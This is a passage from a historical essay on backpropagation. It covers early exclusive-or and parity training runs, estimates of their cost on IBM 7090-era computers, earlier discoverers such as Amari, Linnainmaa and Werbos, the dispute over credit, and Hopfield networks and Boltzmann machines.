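The best-known exclusive-or run used one hidden unit, with the inputs also connected directly to the output. It took 558 sweeps through the four input patterns, or 2,232 presentations, with a learning rate (η) of 0.5. A sigmoid unit can't reach exactly 0 or 1 without infinitely large weights, so the researchers generally used 0.1 and 0.9 as targets.

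The network ended with weights of −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input to the output, and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output. The threshold weights were 2.2 for the hidden unit and 6.3 for the output. Putting the four patterns through these weights gives:

| Input | Hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.88 |
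| (1, 1) | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Nobody had specified what the hidden unit should detect. Here it turns on when neither input is on, and shuts the output off. When both inputs are on, their direct connections are enough to shut the output off. A person wiring up exclusive-or would probably make the hidden unit detect that both inputs are on.

Papert used this run to ask whether one should be more impressed that the machine learned at all or that it learned "so slowly and laboriously". Part of the slowness came from the settings, so the 558 sweeps don't measure how hard exclusive-or is. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, varied the settings in exclusive-or networks without direct connections. With η at 0.25, the average number of presentations needed fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. With eight hidden units, raising η from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average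 from about 450 to about 68, but higher values made learning unstable.

Parity on four inputs was a more direct answer to Minsky and Papert, since parity was one of their hardest cases. The network had four hidden units, no direct connections from input to output, and 25 weights, including thresholds. It found a solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns, or 45,200 in all. The solution reversed the hand-built parity design, so that the number of hidden units that were on equalled the number of inputs that were off.

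The *Nature* article has a prettier example, in which a network with only two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its centre. After training, the weights from each pair of mirror-image inputs were equal and opposite, so a symmetrical row cancelled out to zero. The weights on each side were also in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no other row could cancel out. Training took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 patterns, and each weight change included nine tenths of the previous one. This "momentum" speeds up progress along the floor of a narrow valley in the error surface, where plain gradient descent tends to bounce from side to side.

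### Would a computer of the 1960s have been fast enough?

In these runs, the forward pass needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, the backward pass needs no more than that, and updating the weights takes about one more of each per weight. The parity run therefore needs about 75 multiply-adds per presentation, or about 3.4 million over 45,200 presentations.

IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959) lists the speeds of the company's new transistor computer beside those of the 709, the vacuum-tube machine it replaced. The 7090 took 14.6 microseconds for a floating-point addition and 26.5 for a multiplication, including the trip to memory, so a multiply-add took 41.1 microseconds. The 709 needed 84 and 170. The same sum works for the other runs:

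| Task | Weights | Presentations | Multiply-adds | Time on a 709 | Time on a 7090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 7 | 2,232 | 47,000 | 12 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Parity, four inputs | 25 | 45,200 | 3.4 million | 14 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Symmetry, six inputs | 17 | 91,200 | 4.7 million | 20 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Family trees | 630 | 150,000 | 284 million | 20 hours | 3.2 hours |

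The last row shows the largest task in the *Nature* article. A network with several hidden layers learned family relationships, such as who Colin's aunts are, from two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps, and it got the other four right. One hidden unit had learned to distinguish the English from the Italians, and another encoded a person's generation.

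These times are too low because they cover only the basic arithmetic. Each presentation of a parity pattern also needs five sigmoids. If a program spent the equivalent of 20 multiply-adds on each sigmoid, that would add about three minutes on the 7090. Loops and moving numbers in and out of registers might double or triple the total, to roughly a quarter of an hour. That was an ordinary job, since IBM's *709 7090 General Information Manual* (1960) gives as a typical problem a set of 800 equations that takes eight million operations to solve, slightly more than the total number of additions and multiplications in the parity run.

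Rosenblatt's group had already simulated networks far larger than this one. Some of Kesler's perceptrons had 20 hidden units, with 50 connections to each.

On this evidence, Papert was right that the demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He went further in an interview, saying that anybody could have done them "without much funding even in the 1960s", which also holds up for exclusive-or and parity. Minsky told the same interviewer that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, since backpropagation typically takes 100,000 repetitions. But 100,000 presentations to the parity network would have needed about five minutes of arithmetic on a 7090, which was already a decade old in 1970.

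The toy problems didn't require the backward pass. Any of the early groups could have trained the parity network by using smooth units and nudging its 25 weights one at a time to estimate the gradient. This would have taken about 30 million multiply-adds, or 21 minutes on a 7090 before overheads. At the scale of exclusive-or, the missing step in the 1960s was therefore the decision to use smooth units and follow the slope. The backward pass became essential only for bigger networks such as the one for family trees, where nudging would have turned three hours of arithmetic into four weeks.

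### What the estimate leaves out

Although the 7090's processor was fast, its users handed their jobs to a trained operator and waited hours or days for the results, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 7090 Data Processing System*. The estimate also assumes that the researcher already knew what to run. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had to find suitable learning rates, starting weights and numbers of hidden units, and Chauvin's results show how much these matter. Someone who chose a bad learning rate might have seen the weights swing wildly, or barely move, and given up on a sound idea. A programmer could have put dozens of exclusive-or runs with different settings into a single job, so the wait would have mattered most on problems where each result determined what to try next.

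A 7090 also cost millions of dollars, so most researchers could only get time on someone else's machine. A funded group could afford fifteen minutes on one. But a hundred experiments with the family trees, at three hours or more each, would have been very hard to justify for a method with no convergence theorem, and NETtalk was about thirty times larger still.

Minsky's doubts are much stronger on larger tasks. Parity is a harsh example because every extra input doubles the number of patterns. With 20 inputs and 20 hidden units, one sweep through all the patterns would have taken a 7090 about 16 hours, and the four-input version needed 2,825 sweeps. Most useful tasks don't require a network to see every possible input, but in 1970 nobody could have known how many examples or repetitions a real task would need, even after doing the tiny runs.

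Special hardware would probably not have closed the gap. A computer engineer commenting on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that early computers were affordable because they reused one small arithmetic unit to run any program, whereas a network built in hardware needs a great many connections at once. The engineer thinks boards that ran perceptrons and backpropagation were possible but unavoidably expensive. This is a good reason to doubt that neural networks could have been useful products twenty years earlier, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a researcher with an account at a computing centre could have tested whether a hidden layer could learn.

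## Who else had the method before 1986, and why did it not spread?

In Tokyo in 1967 and 1968, Shun-ichi Amari and his student Saito tested whether a hidden layer could learn by following the slope of the error, training a small multilayer network by gradient descent. Control engineers had already been computing derivatives backwards for several years, and in 1970 a Finnish student described the efficient general method in a thesis about rounding errors. At about the same time Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out how to apply such a method to neural networks and offered it to Minsky, who turned it down.

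Who "had backpropagation" before 1986 depends on what the word covers. Computing derivatives backwards through a long calculation is a general mathematical method that doesn't require a neural network, and hidden units can be trained without a backward pass. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the efficient backward calculation to train hidden units, and then showed what the units had learned. Most of their predecessors had done only part of this.

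| Who | When | Efficient backward pass? | Trained hidden units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley, Bryson, Ho | 1960–1969 | Yes, from one stage to the one before | No |
| Ivakhnenko and Lapa | from 1965 | No | Yes, one layer at a time |
| Amari and Saito | 1967–1968 | No | Yes, by gradient descent |
| Linnainmaa | 1970 | Yes, for any calculation | No |
| Werbos | 1971–1982 | Yes, for any calculation | Proposed it, but applied the method to forecasting |
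| Parker | 1985 | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun | 1985 | A related scheme that sent back targets | Yes |

### Control theory

Henry Kelley published a forerunner of backpropagation in 1960, in control theory, which deals with steering things such as aircraft and rockets. The problem is to choose a sequence of control settings that brings the craft to the right final state.

For example, suppose a car starts from rest, loses a tenth of its speed every second, and gains some speed each second from a push on the pedal. The driver wants a speed of 10 after three seconds. With a push of 2 each time, the speeds are 2, 3.8 and 5.42, so the car ends up 4.58 too slow. The driver can work out how much each push matters by starting from the last one. The speed added by the third push remains in full, while 0.9 of the second and 0.81 of the first remain. Multiplying the shortfall by these factors gives 4.58 for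 the third push, 4.12 for the second and 3.71 for the first. If the driver raises each push by 0.3 times its result, the final speed becomes 8.81, and repeating the procedure brings it closer to 10.

Stuart Dreyfus derived the method in 1962 using only the chain rule, and Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho set it out in a 1969 textbook. Michael Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has written that one early application was to the thrusts of the Apollo spaceships. In a problem like this, each second corresponds to a layer of a neural network, each push to a weight, and the shortfall carried back through the seconds to the error signal.

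The match with backpropagation is not exact. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, points out that the control engineers multiplied whole tables of derivatives from each stage to the one before. They did not explicitly handle connections that skip a stage, or the work saved when most entries in a table are zero. The saving is large in a network. Two layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them, so a table showing how each weight affects each unit in the later layer has a million entries. All but 10,000 are zero, because a weight directly affects only the unit it leads into. Schmidhuber allows that the engineers may have thought such savings too obvious to mention.

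I would not put much weight on this difference, and neither did Yann LeCun, who rediscovered a version of the method. He wrote in 1988 that one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, among others, with backpropagation. But he thought its use in networks of simple units was new, and wrote that "the concepts are new, if not the algorithm."

### Networks that grew layer by layer

In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a way to train networks with any number of layers. It needs no backward pass:

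1. Build many candidate units, each of which combines a few inputs, typically two, and can multiply them together.
2. Fit each unit's weights by regression, so that its own output comes as close as possible to the final target.
3. Test the units on a separate set of examples and discard the poor ones.
4. Use the outputs of the survivors as inputs to a new layer, and continue until another layer no longer helps.

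Ivakhnenko got around the credit assignment problem by giving every hidden unit the same target as the whole network. One such unit can learn exclusive-or by itself, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the right answer for all four inputs. By 1971 he had described a network with eight layers. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, calls his method the first general, working learning algorithm for deep networks, and says that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book addressed a problem that Ivakhnenko and Lapa had already solved.

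That goes too far, because Ivakhnenko's method keeps a unit only if it is useful on its own. Consider parity on four inputs, with all 16 patterns equally common. Knowing any two inputs tells you nothing about whether the total is odd. The best any two-input unit can do is answer ½ every time, so the first layer gives the second nothing to build on. The backpropagation network of 1985 did learn this task. On tasks where pairs of inputs do carry some information, Ivakhnenko's method worked well enough to remain popular in Eastern Europe into this century.

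### Amari's gradient descent

In 1967 Amari proposed a method much closer to that of 1986. He suggested training all the layers at once, from scratch, by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on one randomly drawn example at a time. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro had published the general technique in 1951. Amari and Saito tried it on a five-layer network with two adjustable layers, which learned to separate classes that were not linearly separable.

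Amari gave up hard thresholds and used gradient descent, a step the American groups missed. He did not have the efficient backward pass, and Schmidhuber grants that backpropagation is generally faster, but the difference would hardly have mattered for a network this small. Rumelhart said in a 1995 interview that he believed Amari had made the discovery independently but "didn't do anything with it". This is a little harsh, since Amari had trained a network, but he did turn to other questions, such as associative memory, and nobody else followed up the result.

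### Linnainmaa's rounding errors

Seppo Linnainmaa, a member of the University of Helsinki's first computer science class, was studying rounding errors, not learning. A computer rounds off nearly every intermediate result, and he wanted to estimate how far these errors together could shift the final answer. Andreas Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that the idea for the method came to Linnainmaa one afternoon in 1970 in a Copenhagen park.

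A short calculation shows what he needed. Start with a = 2 and b = 3, and compute

c = a × b = 6

d = b + c = 9

e = c × d = 54

How much does the answer e change if there is a small error in one of the other numbers? Work backwards:

- An error in d is multiplied by c, which is 6.
- An error in c is multiplied by 9 through the last step, and by another 6 because it also changes d, which makes 15.
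- An error in b is multiplied by 2 × 15 through c and by 6 through d, which makes 36.
- An error in a is multiplied by 3 × 15, which is 45.

If rounding makes c too large by 0.01, the answer will be too large by about 0.15. The step for c adds up c's effects on the answer through everything that uses c, just as backpropagation adds up the error signals of all the units that a hidden unit feeds. If the answer is a network's error and the starting numbers are its weights, the method is backpropagation. Griewank shows that the backward calculation needs at most about three times as many multiplications as the original, however many starting numbers there are.

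Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish, published some of it in English only in 1976, and never promoted its method as an efficient way to compute slopes. Hardly anyone noticed until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Specialists in optimisation could have used the method. In 1982 one of them, Philip Wolfe, was still correcting what he called a common misconception, that finding the slope for n variables takes about n + 1 times as much computation as calculating the function itself. Griewank rediscovered the method in 1987, a year after the *Nature* article, when a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged him to find a function whose slopes could not be computed efficiently.

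### Werbos at Harvard

Werbos came to the method through Freud. He had concluded that Hebb's rule is not enough when many inputs act together, because it only measures correlations, and he wanted a similar rule that would work. In his reading of Freud, if thought A leads to thought B and B carries an emotional charge, some of that charge flows back to A, in proportion to B's charge and to the strength of the link. If the charge is an error signal and the strength of the link is a weight, the amount that flows back to A is the product that backpropagation sends back to a hidden unit.

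In 1970 or 1971 Werbos took the idea to Ho, who had co-written the control theory textbook. In a 1993 interview, which Liu quotes in an online history of backpropagation, Werbos said he had asked to use the method for a computer course, and that Ho made him take an incomplete and told him to prove some theorems first. In a later interview, Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he recalled Ho saying, "Not in a million years would this ever work." If this is right, Ho did not recognise a close relative of a method he had published when a student applied it to pattern recognition. But Werbos is the only witness, and his accounts differ on details. In 1993 he said that Ho was on his thesis committee, and in 2021 he said that Ho was not.

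The committee told Werbos to find a reputable patron. He tried Grossberg, who by Werbos's account said that the work had either been done before or was wrong. He then tried the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, who objected to any talk of purpose in the brain. Werbos cut his theory down to a 20-page paper on training a multilayer perceptron, with units whose output was made of straight-line pieces. The response was that this would work but was "too trivial and simple to be worthy of a Harvard Ph.D. thesis".

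Werbos's support had stopped by then, and for three months he lived in a slum apartment on soybean and chicken-neck soup. The political scientist Karl Deutsch rescued him. Deutsch had a theory of how nationalism develops, and a series of graduate students had failed to fit it to data. The standard statistical method took too much computing time, so Werbos programmed backpropagation, which he called "dynamic feedback", and it worked. He finished his thesis, *Beyond Regression*, in 1974. It contained a general proof of the method and a short discussion of neural networks, but the application was political forecasting. He had also added the method to a statistics program at MIT, and he said the program's manual was the first publication of backpropagation.

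The committee first found the idea unbelievable, when it was presented as a complete theory of the mind based on Freud, and then trivial, when it was presented as an exercise in the chain rule with no results. A small network that had learned exclusive-or might have answered both objections.

### The meeting with Minsky

Werbos also sought support from Minsky, whom he went to see in 1970 or 1971. Both men later confirmed that Werbos had shown Minsky the idea, but they gave different reasons for Minsky's refusal.

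In Werbos's 1993 account, he told Minsky that the way to train several layers was to give up the threshold unit, and he brought a neurophysiology textbook to support the idea. Its recordings showed neurons firing in volleys whose strength varied continuously, so a smooth output was a reasonable model of a neuron. Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator", and that nobody would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists. In an interview a few years earlier, Werbos had made the refusal sound more personal, with Minsky calling the work unpromising and saying he did not want Werbos at MIT. In 2021 Werbos added that he had offered to make Minsky a co-author, so that the solution to the problem in *Perceptrons* would not embarrass him.

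Minsky brought up Werbos himself when an interviewer asked him about funding, though the interviewer had to supply the name. He said that Werbos had indeed thought of backpropagation, but that it was "not a good discovery" because it learned slowly and would probably get stuck in local minima, and he did not mention neurons or reputations.

Both reasons may have played a part. Minsky was speaking after backpropagation had become famous, when he was still arguing that it would not scale up, so he may have attributed his later objections to his younger self. Werbos's story also became more flattering to him over the years. The two men agree that by 1971 Minsky, the best-known critic of perceptrons, had heard of a method for training hidden layers and did not think it worth pursuing, and I think that is the safest conclusion.

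Minsky had some experience with gradient descent from the "jitters" machine, which estimated one derivative at a time. It had many adjustable settings but only one signal measuring its performance. Werbos said that Minsky gave him a report on the machine, which Minsky had deliberately never published, and that the machine's failure had turned Minsky against this kind of learning. Liu found no descriptions of the machine except those by Werbos. If Werbos's account is accurate, Minsky rejected gradient descent after trying the version that needs the most computation.

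### From the thesis to the conference paper

In 1975 Werbos gave a copy of his thesis to Laveen Kanal, a pattern recognition researcher at the University of Maryland, who lost it under the papers on his desk. Kanal later wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned multilayer neural networks, or whether he had lost so much interest in the subject that a different title would have made no difference.

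Werbos then worked for the government, and this did little to spread the method. A 1978 article stated that dynamic feedback could compute all the derivatives in a single sweep and was useful for AI, but the appendix explaining how was cut to meet the journal's page limit. At the Department of Energy he applied the method to a model of the natural gas market, and for years his employers considered the results too sensitive to publish.

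In 1981 Werbos finally presented the method at a conference and listed neural networks among its uses. The published abstract of *Applications of advances in nonlinear sensitivity analysis* (Werbos, 1982) lists "artificial intelligence and neuron modelling" after the analysis of models, statistical estimation and optimisation. Readers had to write to Room 7413 at the Department of Energy in Washington for the details and derivations.

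At about the same time, Werbos had asked an official, Charles Smith, to support work on neural networks. According to Werbos, Smith told him that the idea was workable but that he was not the right person, and later helped finance Rumelhart's group. Werbos came to believe that his idea had reached the group by word of mouth. As evidence that it was circulating, he recalled a party near Harvard in the 1970s where a stranger told him about a "continuous feedback" method that someone was writing a thesis on.

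Rumelhart denied it, saying that he had never heard of Werbos until well after his group had published and that, as far as he knew, the work was "entirely hidden". The available evidence favours him. Smith is the only known link between the two, and nobody has shown that he passed on anything technical. Two other people found similar methods without any known contact with Werbos, so Rumelhart's group could have done so too. David Parker, in the United States, had apparently been working on his since about 1982 and published it in 1985. LeCun published his in France the same year. LeCun's version sent back desired outputs for the hidden units instead of slopes, and Rumelhart considered Parker's closer to his own.

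### Why nobody took it up

The all-or-none model of the neuron can't be the general reason the method did not spread, though it may have been Minsky's objection. It did not stop Amari from using gradient descent, and Widrow did not care whether his units resembled neurons. Ho, by Werbos's account, had a different objection: he doubted that the algorithm would work at all.

Distrust of hill-climbing is a good explanation for why the method did not spread at MIT. Papert told an interviewer that everybody had known about hill-climbing for years, that it was "in the culture", and that an earlier backpropagation would have made no difference. That may describe what he and Minsky knew, but Widrow, who had been using gradient descent on single layers since 1960, said that his group "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Control engineers, meanwhile, trusted gradient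 methods enough to use them for control.

The separation between fields explains much more. Besides Linnainmaa and the control engineers, Griewank's list of people who arrived at the backward calculation includes a group modelling chemical processes, another optimising electronic circuits, weather forecasters fitting models to observations, and Bernt Speelpenning, who in 1980 was trying to generate efficient computer code. Each field had its own name for the calculation. *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets* (Werbos, 2006) gives the reverse mode and the full adjoint method as other names for backpropagation, so a neural network researcher would not have known what to look for in the literature. Ho's reaction suggests that even sharing an office would not always have helped.

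Language was a smaller barrier than timing. Linnainmaa's thesis was in Finnish, but Amari published his 1967 proposal in English in an American engineering journal, and Ivakhnenko's account of his eight-layer network also appeared in one. Widrow's group and the one at SRI, which would have had the most use for Amari's article, had left the subject by about 1966, a year before it came out.

Werbos's low standing clearly hurt him, as he was a student with a theory about Freud and then a civil servant in an unrelated job. Reputation explains little about the others. Amari was an established academic, yet his work on hidden layers had no more influence in America than Werbos's did.

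Liu guesses at several reasons why the pioneers of the 1960s missed the method and ranks chance first, ahead of the all-or-none neuron and the habit of thinking in logical functions. Chance probably explains some of the near misses, such as the one involving Kanal's untidy desk. Only a few dozen people in America were working on hidden layers around 1962, so it would not be very surprising if none of them had the right idea. If chance were the only cause, though, the discoveries should be scattered over the years. But the three American groups found nothing in the 1960s, and then Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun all found the method or something close to it between about 1982 and 1985. One candidate for what made it easier to find, or more worth looking for, is computing, which Schmidhuber estimates became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. Another is that more people were again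 looking for a way to train hidden units.

In the 1970s, almost nobody wanted a training method for hidden layers, and the few who might have wanted one had not seen a convincing demonstration. Amari and Saito had trained a network, but hardly anyone outside Japan seems to have known about it. Werbos showed people his algorithm and a general proof, but no results from a trained network. The toy problems of 1985 would have taken only a few minutes on a 1960s computer, so he could probably have run one, and I suspect that would have helped him more than the proof. It might still not have been enough in 1974, when the people most likely to be impressed were scattered and hardly knew of one another.

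### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, has campaigned for years to have the earlier inventors recognised. He concedes an apparent conflict of interest, since his histories also feature his own group's work prominently. In 2020 he objected to a prize for Geoffrey Hinton, partly over backpropagation, and Synced (2020) reported Hinton's reply: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Hinton said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his colleagues had not cited these people in their first publications because they did not know the history. He claimed only to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and said this was what made it popular.

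The argument over credit resumed when Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) reported that the prize was for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. According to Fortune (2024), critics including Schmidhuber thought the committee had overlooked Werbos and Amari. *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, in Gary Marcus's newsletter, included a defence of Werbos, whose writer admitted that Werbos had marketed his work badly but argued that good marketing does not confer priority, just as Voltaire did not become the discoverer of Newton's ideas by promoting them in Europe. Grossberg, who had turned Werbos away half a century earlier, now listed him among those who had developed backpropagation before Hinton.

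When Bradford (2025), in *IAIFI Research Panel*, invited a machine learning mailing list to a discussion of the Nobel Prize for the Hopfield network and Hinton's Boltzmann machine, Schmidhuber replied that it was "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". His main charges are that Amari published the essentials of the Hopfield network in 1972, ten years before Hopfield, and that Hinton and his colleagues never cited Ivakhnenko's or Amari's training of hidden units. He has less to complain about on backpropagation, and acknowledges that the committee's background paper correctly cites Linnainmaa for the method and Werbos for applying it to neural networks.

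The word "plagiarism" seems wrong for the 1986 papers. Schmidhuber uses it to include unintentional cases, but most people take it to mean copying, and there is no good evidence that Rumelhart's group copied anyone. His complaint that later surveys left out Linnainmaa and Amari is stronger. Not knowing their work in 1986 is understandable, but it is a poor excuse for omitting that work after others had pointed it out.

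Recent authors tend to mention the predecessors but disagree about whom to credit first. *Why are we living the age of AI applications right now?* (2025) credits Linnainmaa with introducing the algorithm in 1970 and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams with popularising it. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to optimal control and to Werbos's thesis.

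## Why did its rediscoverers of 1982 take until 1986 to publish it?

Rumelhart worked out backpropagation in 1982 and then spent about two years mostly on other methods. He told Hinton about it in 1982, but Hinton argued that it would not work. Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, his own method for training hidden units, and worked on it until about 1984. They then returned to backpropagation and wrote it up in the spring of 1985. Ordinary publishing delays account for the rest.

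Most of this story rests on the participants' memories. *Talking Nets* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1998), a book of interviews, contains the fullest accounts. *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1993) was recorded on 30 March 1993, according to its archive record, about eleven years after the discovery. Papers from the 1980s confirm several of the dates and some of the motives, but nobody can check the conversations.

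### What brought researchers back

Interest in neural networks first returned for reasons unrelated to backpropagation. Hinton wrote his doctorate in Britain under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who gave up neural networks for symbolic AI at about the time Hinton arrived and spent years urging him to do the same. Hinton then took a research post in San Diego with Rumelhart and the psychologist Donald Norman. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast series *Machine Learning* that it was "a huge liberation" to work where people did not think neural networks were obvious nonsense.

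Rumelhart and Norman started out with symbolic theories of the mind. Around 1970 Rumelhart had taught courses on both *Perceptrons* and *Semantic Information Processing*, a collection of work on symbolic AI that Minsky edited, and had based his research on the second. According to the Golden Goose Award, a prize for federally funded research, he became dissatisfied with symbolic theories in the mid-1970s. People understand garbled sentences and recognise half-hidden objects, but symbolic programs coped badly with missing or wrong information. Norman wanted models that could handle it.

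Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard added an argument about speed in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognise a face in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must finish in fewer than a hundred successive steps, while AI programs of the time needed millions. The brain could only do this in so few steps if many neurons worked at once, as the units of a neural network do.

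At a small meeting that Anderson and Hinton organised in La Jolla in 1979, Rumelhart met researchers who had worked on such networks through the 1970s. On a later train journey, he decided the subject deserved five years of his time. Hinton was due back in San Diego that December for about six months, so Rumelhart proposed to his colleague James McClelland that the three of them meet every day and go through everything known about neural networks. "Six months, that's plenty of time for doing this," he remembered thinking. The meetings grew into the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group, and the planned book came out in two volumes in 1986.

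Learning was not the group's main interest at first. In the model of reading that McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981, each unit stood for a letter or word they had chosen. The model showed how units could settle on an interpretation together, and doing so didn't require a way to train hidden units.

### Hopfield's energy function

From 1981 to 1984, members of the group and a few others also met about once a year in small workshops, which Feldman compared to "a small kind of revolutionary cell". He held one at the University of Rochester in about 1982. The engineer Carver Mead couldn't come, and John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology whom the others had never heard of, spoke instead.

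In 1982 Hopfield published a paper on a network that works as a memory. Every unit connects to every other, and the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. Each unit has the value +1 or −1. To store a pattern x, the designer adds xᵢxⱼ to every weight wᵢⱼ. The units then update one at a time in random order. Each adds up its weighted inputs and becomes +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative.

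Hopfield gave every state of the network a number, its energy:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ is the value of unit i. The energy is low when most pairs of units agree with the weight between them, that is, when units joined by a positive weight have the same value and units joined by a negative weight have opposite values. If a unit has the weighted sum h and its value has the wrong sign, switching it lowers the energy by 2|h|. No update ever raises the energy, and there are only finitely many states, so the network must eventually stop.

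For example, storing the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) in four units sets the weights between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4 to 1, and all the others to −1. The stored pattern has an energy of −6. Suppose the network starts at (1, −1, −1, −1), which has one mistake and an energy of 0. Unit 2 has a weighted sum of 3, so it switches to +1, and the energy drops to −6. The other three units already have the same signs as their sums, so they stay the same and the network has recovered the pattern.

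The equal weights in both directions are essential. If unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 does the opposite of unit 1, the two units will keep switching forever, and no energy function can describe them.

Physicists already knew this formula. It gives the energy of a magnetic material whose atoms each point up or down and influence one another, and the mix of positive and negative weights corresponds to a material called a spin glass. Physicists could apply the tools of statistical physics to memory without learning much about the brain. Hopfield thought the big advance was finding a case where the mathematics was tractable, so that he could show why the network had to settle rather than only demonstrate it in a simulation.

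Hopfield's reputation helped too. He said that physicists would take a paper of his seriously when they might not have read the same paper by somebody else. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who wrote a textbook on neural networks, estimated that by the beginning of 1986, before backpropagation appeared in *Nature*, Hopfield and his early converts had brought in about a third of the people in the field.

Hopfield's network was not entirely new. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, traces versions of it to Rosenblatt in 1960 and to Nakano in Japan in 1971. Hinton told Galanos (2024), who interviewed him for a history of AI at Edinburgh, that David Willshaw's memory network of about 1970 could easily have been seen as an improvement on Hopfield's if it had appeared second.

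The Hopfield network is limited as a learning machine. It can reliably store only about 0.15 patterns per unit, or 15 in a network of 100 units, and it may settle in states that nobody stored. In the four-unit example, the reversed pattern (−1, −1, 1, 1) has the same energy as the stored one, −6. The network also has no hidden units, so it avoids the credit assignment problem without solving it.

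### The Boltzmann machine

Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a brain researcher who had moved to Johns Hopkins, were working on vision. They wanted a network that could weigh many uncertain clues at once, such as the shading and edges in a picture, and settle on the best interpretation. Hopfield's network settles in the nearest low point, which may not be the best. Hopfield and Feldman both remembered the two men's excitement at the Rochester workshop and how quickly they worked on a solution.

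Hinton and Sejnowski made the units random. A unit with the weighted sum s, after subtracting its threshold, switches on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢᐟᵀ)

and otherwise switches off. T is called the temperature, by analogy with the heat that jostles the atoms in a magnet. With a sum of 1, the unit comes on 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 52 per cent of the time at a temperature of 10, and almost always at 0.1. At a high temperature the network often moves to a state of higher energy, which lets it escape from a poor low point. Lowering the temperature slowly, a technique called simulated annealing, then lets it settle in a good one.

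If the network runs long enough at a fixed temperature, it reaches equilibrium and visits each state with a probability proportional to e⁻ᴱᐟᵀ. Ludwig Boltzmann found this law for gases in the nineteenth century, and the network is named after him. Hopfield later called the temperature a trivial addition and said that he had included it in early drafts of his own paper until he ran out of space, but he admired the rule for training hidden units.

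Hinton said he found the rule partly out of fear. He had to give a research talk at Carnegie Mellon in February or March 1983 and was "terrified" that he had no learning algorithm to present. The rule works in two phases:

1. Fix the input units and the output units at their correct values. Let the rest of the network reach equilibrium, and measure how often units i and j are on together. Call this p⁺.
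2. Fix only the input units. Let the network reach equilibrium again, and measure how often the same two units are on together. Call this p⁻.

Every weight then changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = η (p⁺ − p⁻)

Raising the weight between two units lowers the energy of every state in which both are on, so the network visits those states more often. The rule therefore strengthens a connection if its two units are on together more often when the answer is supplied than when the network has to produce it. Once the network behaves the same way with and without the answer, the two frequencies are equal and the weights stop changing. Hidden units need no targets, and each connection uses only information from the two units it joins, which made the rule look much more like something a brain could do.

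p⁺ and p⁻ were hard to measure. Suppose two units are on together 52 per cent of the time in the first phase and 50 per cent in the second. With 100 independent samples in each phase, each measurement has a typical error of about 5 percentage points and their difference an error of about 7, so the network often changes the weight in the wrong direction. Reducing the error in the difference to 1 point takes about 5,000 samples in each phase. The difference shrinks as learning goes on, and every time it halves, detecting it takes four times as many samples. For every example, the network also has to settle before sampling can begin. Backpropagation calculates the slope for each example directly, without sampling noise.

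Hinton kept working on Boltzmann machines because he thought he had found out how the brain learns. In Sana Labs' interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalled that once a month he or Sejnowski would drive the 250 miles between Pittsburgh and Baltimore to spend a weekend working on them. He called it the most exciting research he had ever done. His 1985 paper with Sejnowski and David Ackley supports his memory of how highly he rated the method. In it, they wrote that the credit assignment problem of Rosenblatt's perceptrons "can be solved within the Boltzmann machine formulation".

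### How Rumelhart found backpropagation

Rumelhart had read *Perceptrons* and concluded that he needed a way to train a network with more than one layer, with exclusive-or as the obvious test. He knew that Rosenblatt had tried to send errors back through the layers, but thought Rosenblatt had no principled way of doing it.

He began with Widrow and Hoff's delta rule and assumed that all the units were linear, which makes it easy to see how much each hidden unit matters. Since a network of linear units can do no more than a single layer, he then restored the sigmoids and approximated each one with a straight line near its current value. This gave him the backpropagation formula.

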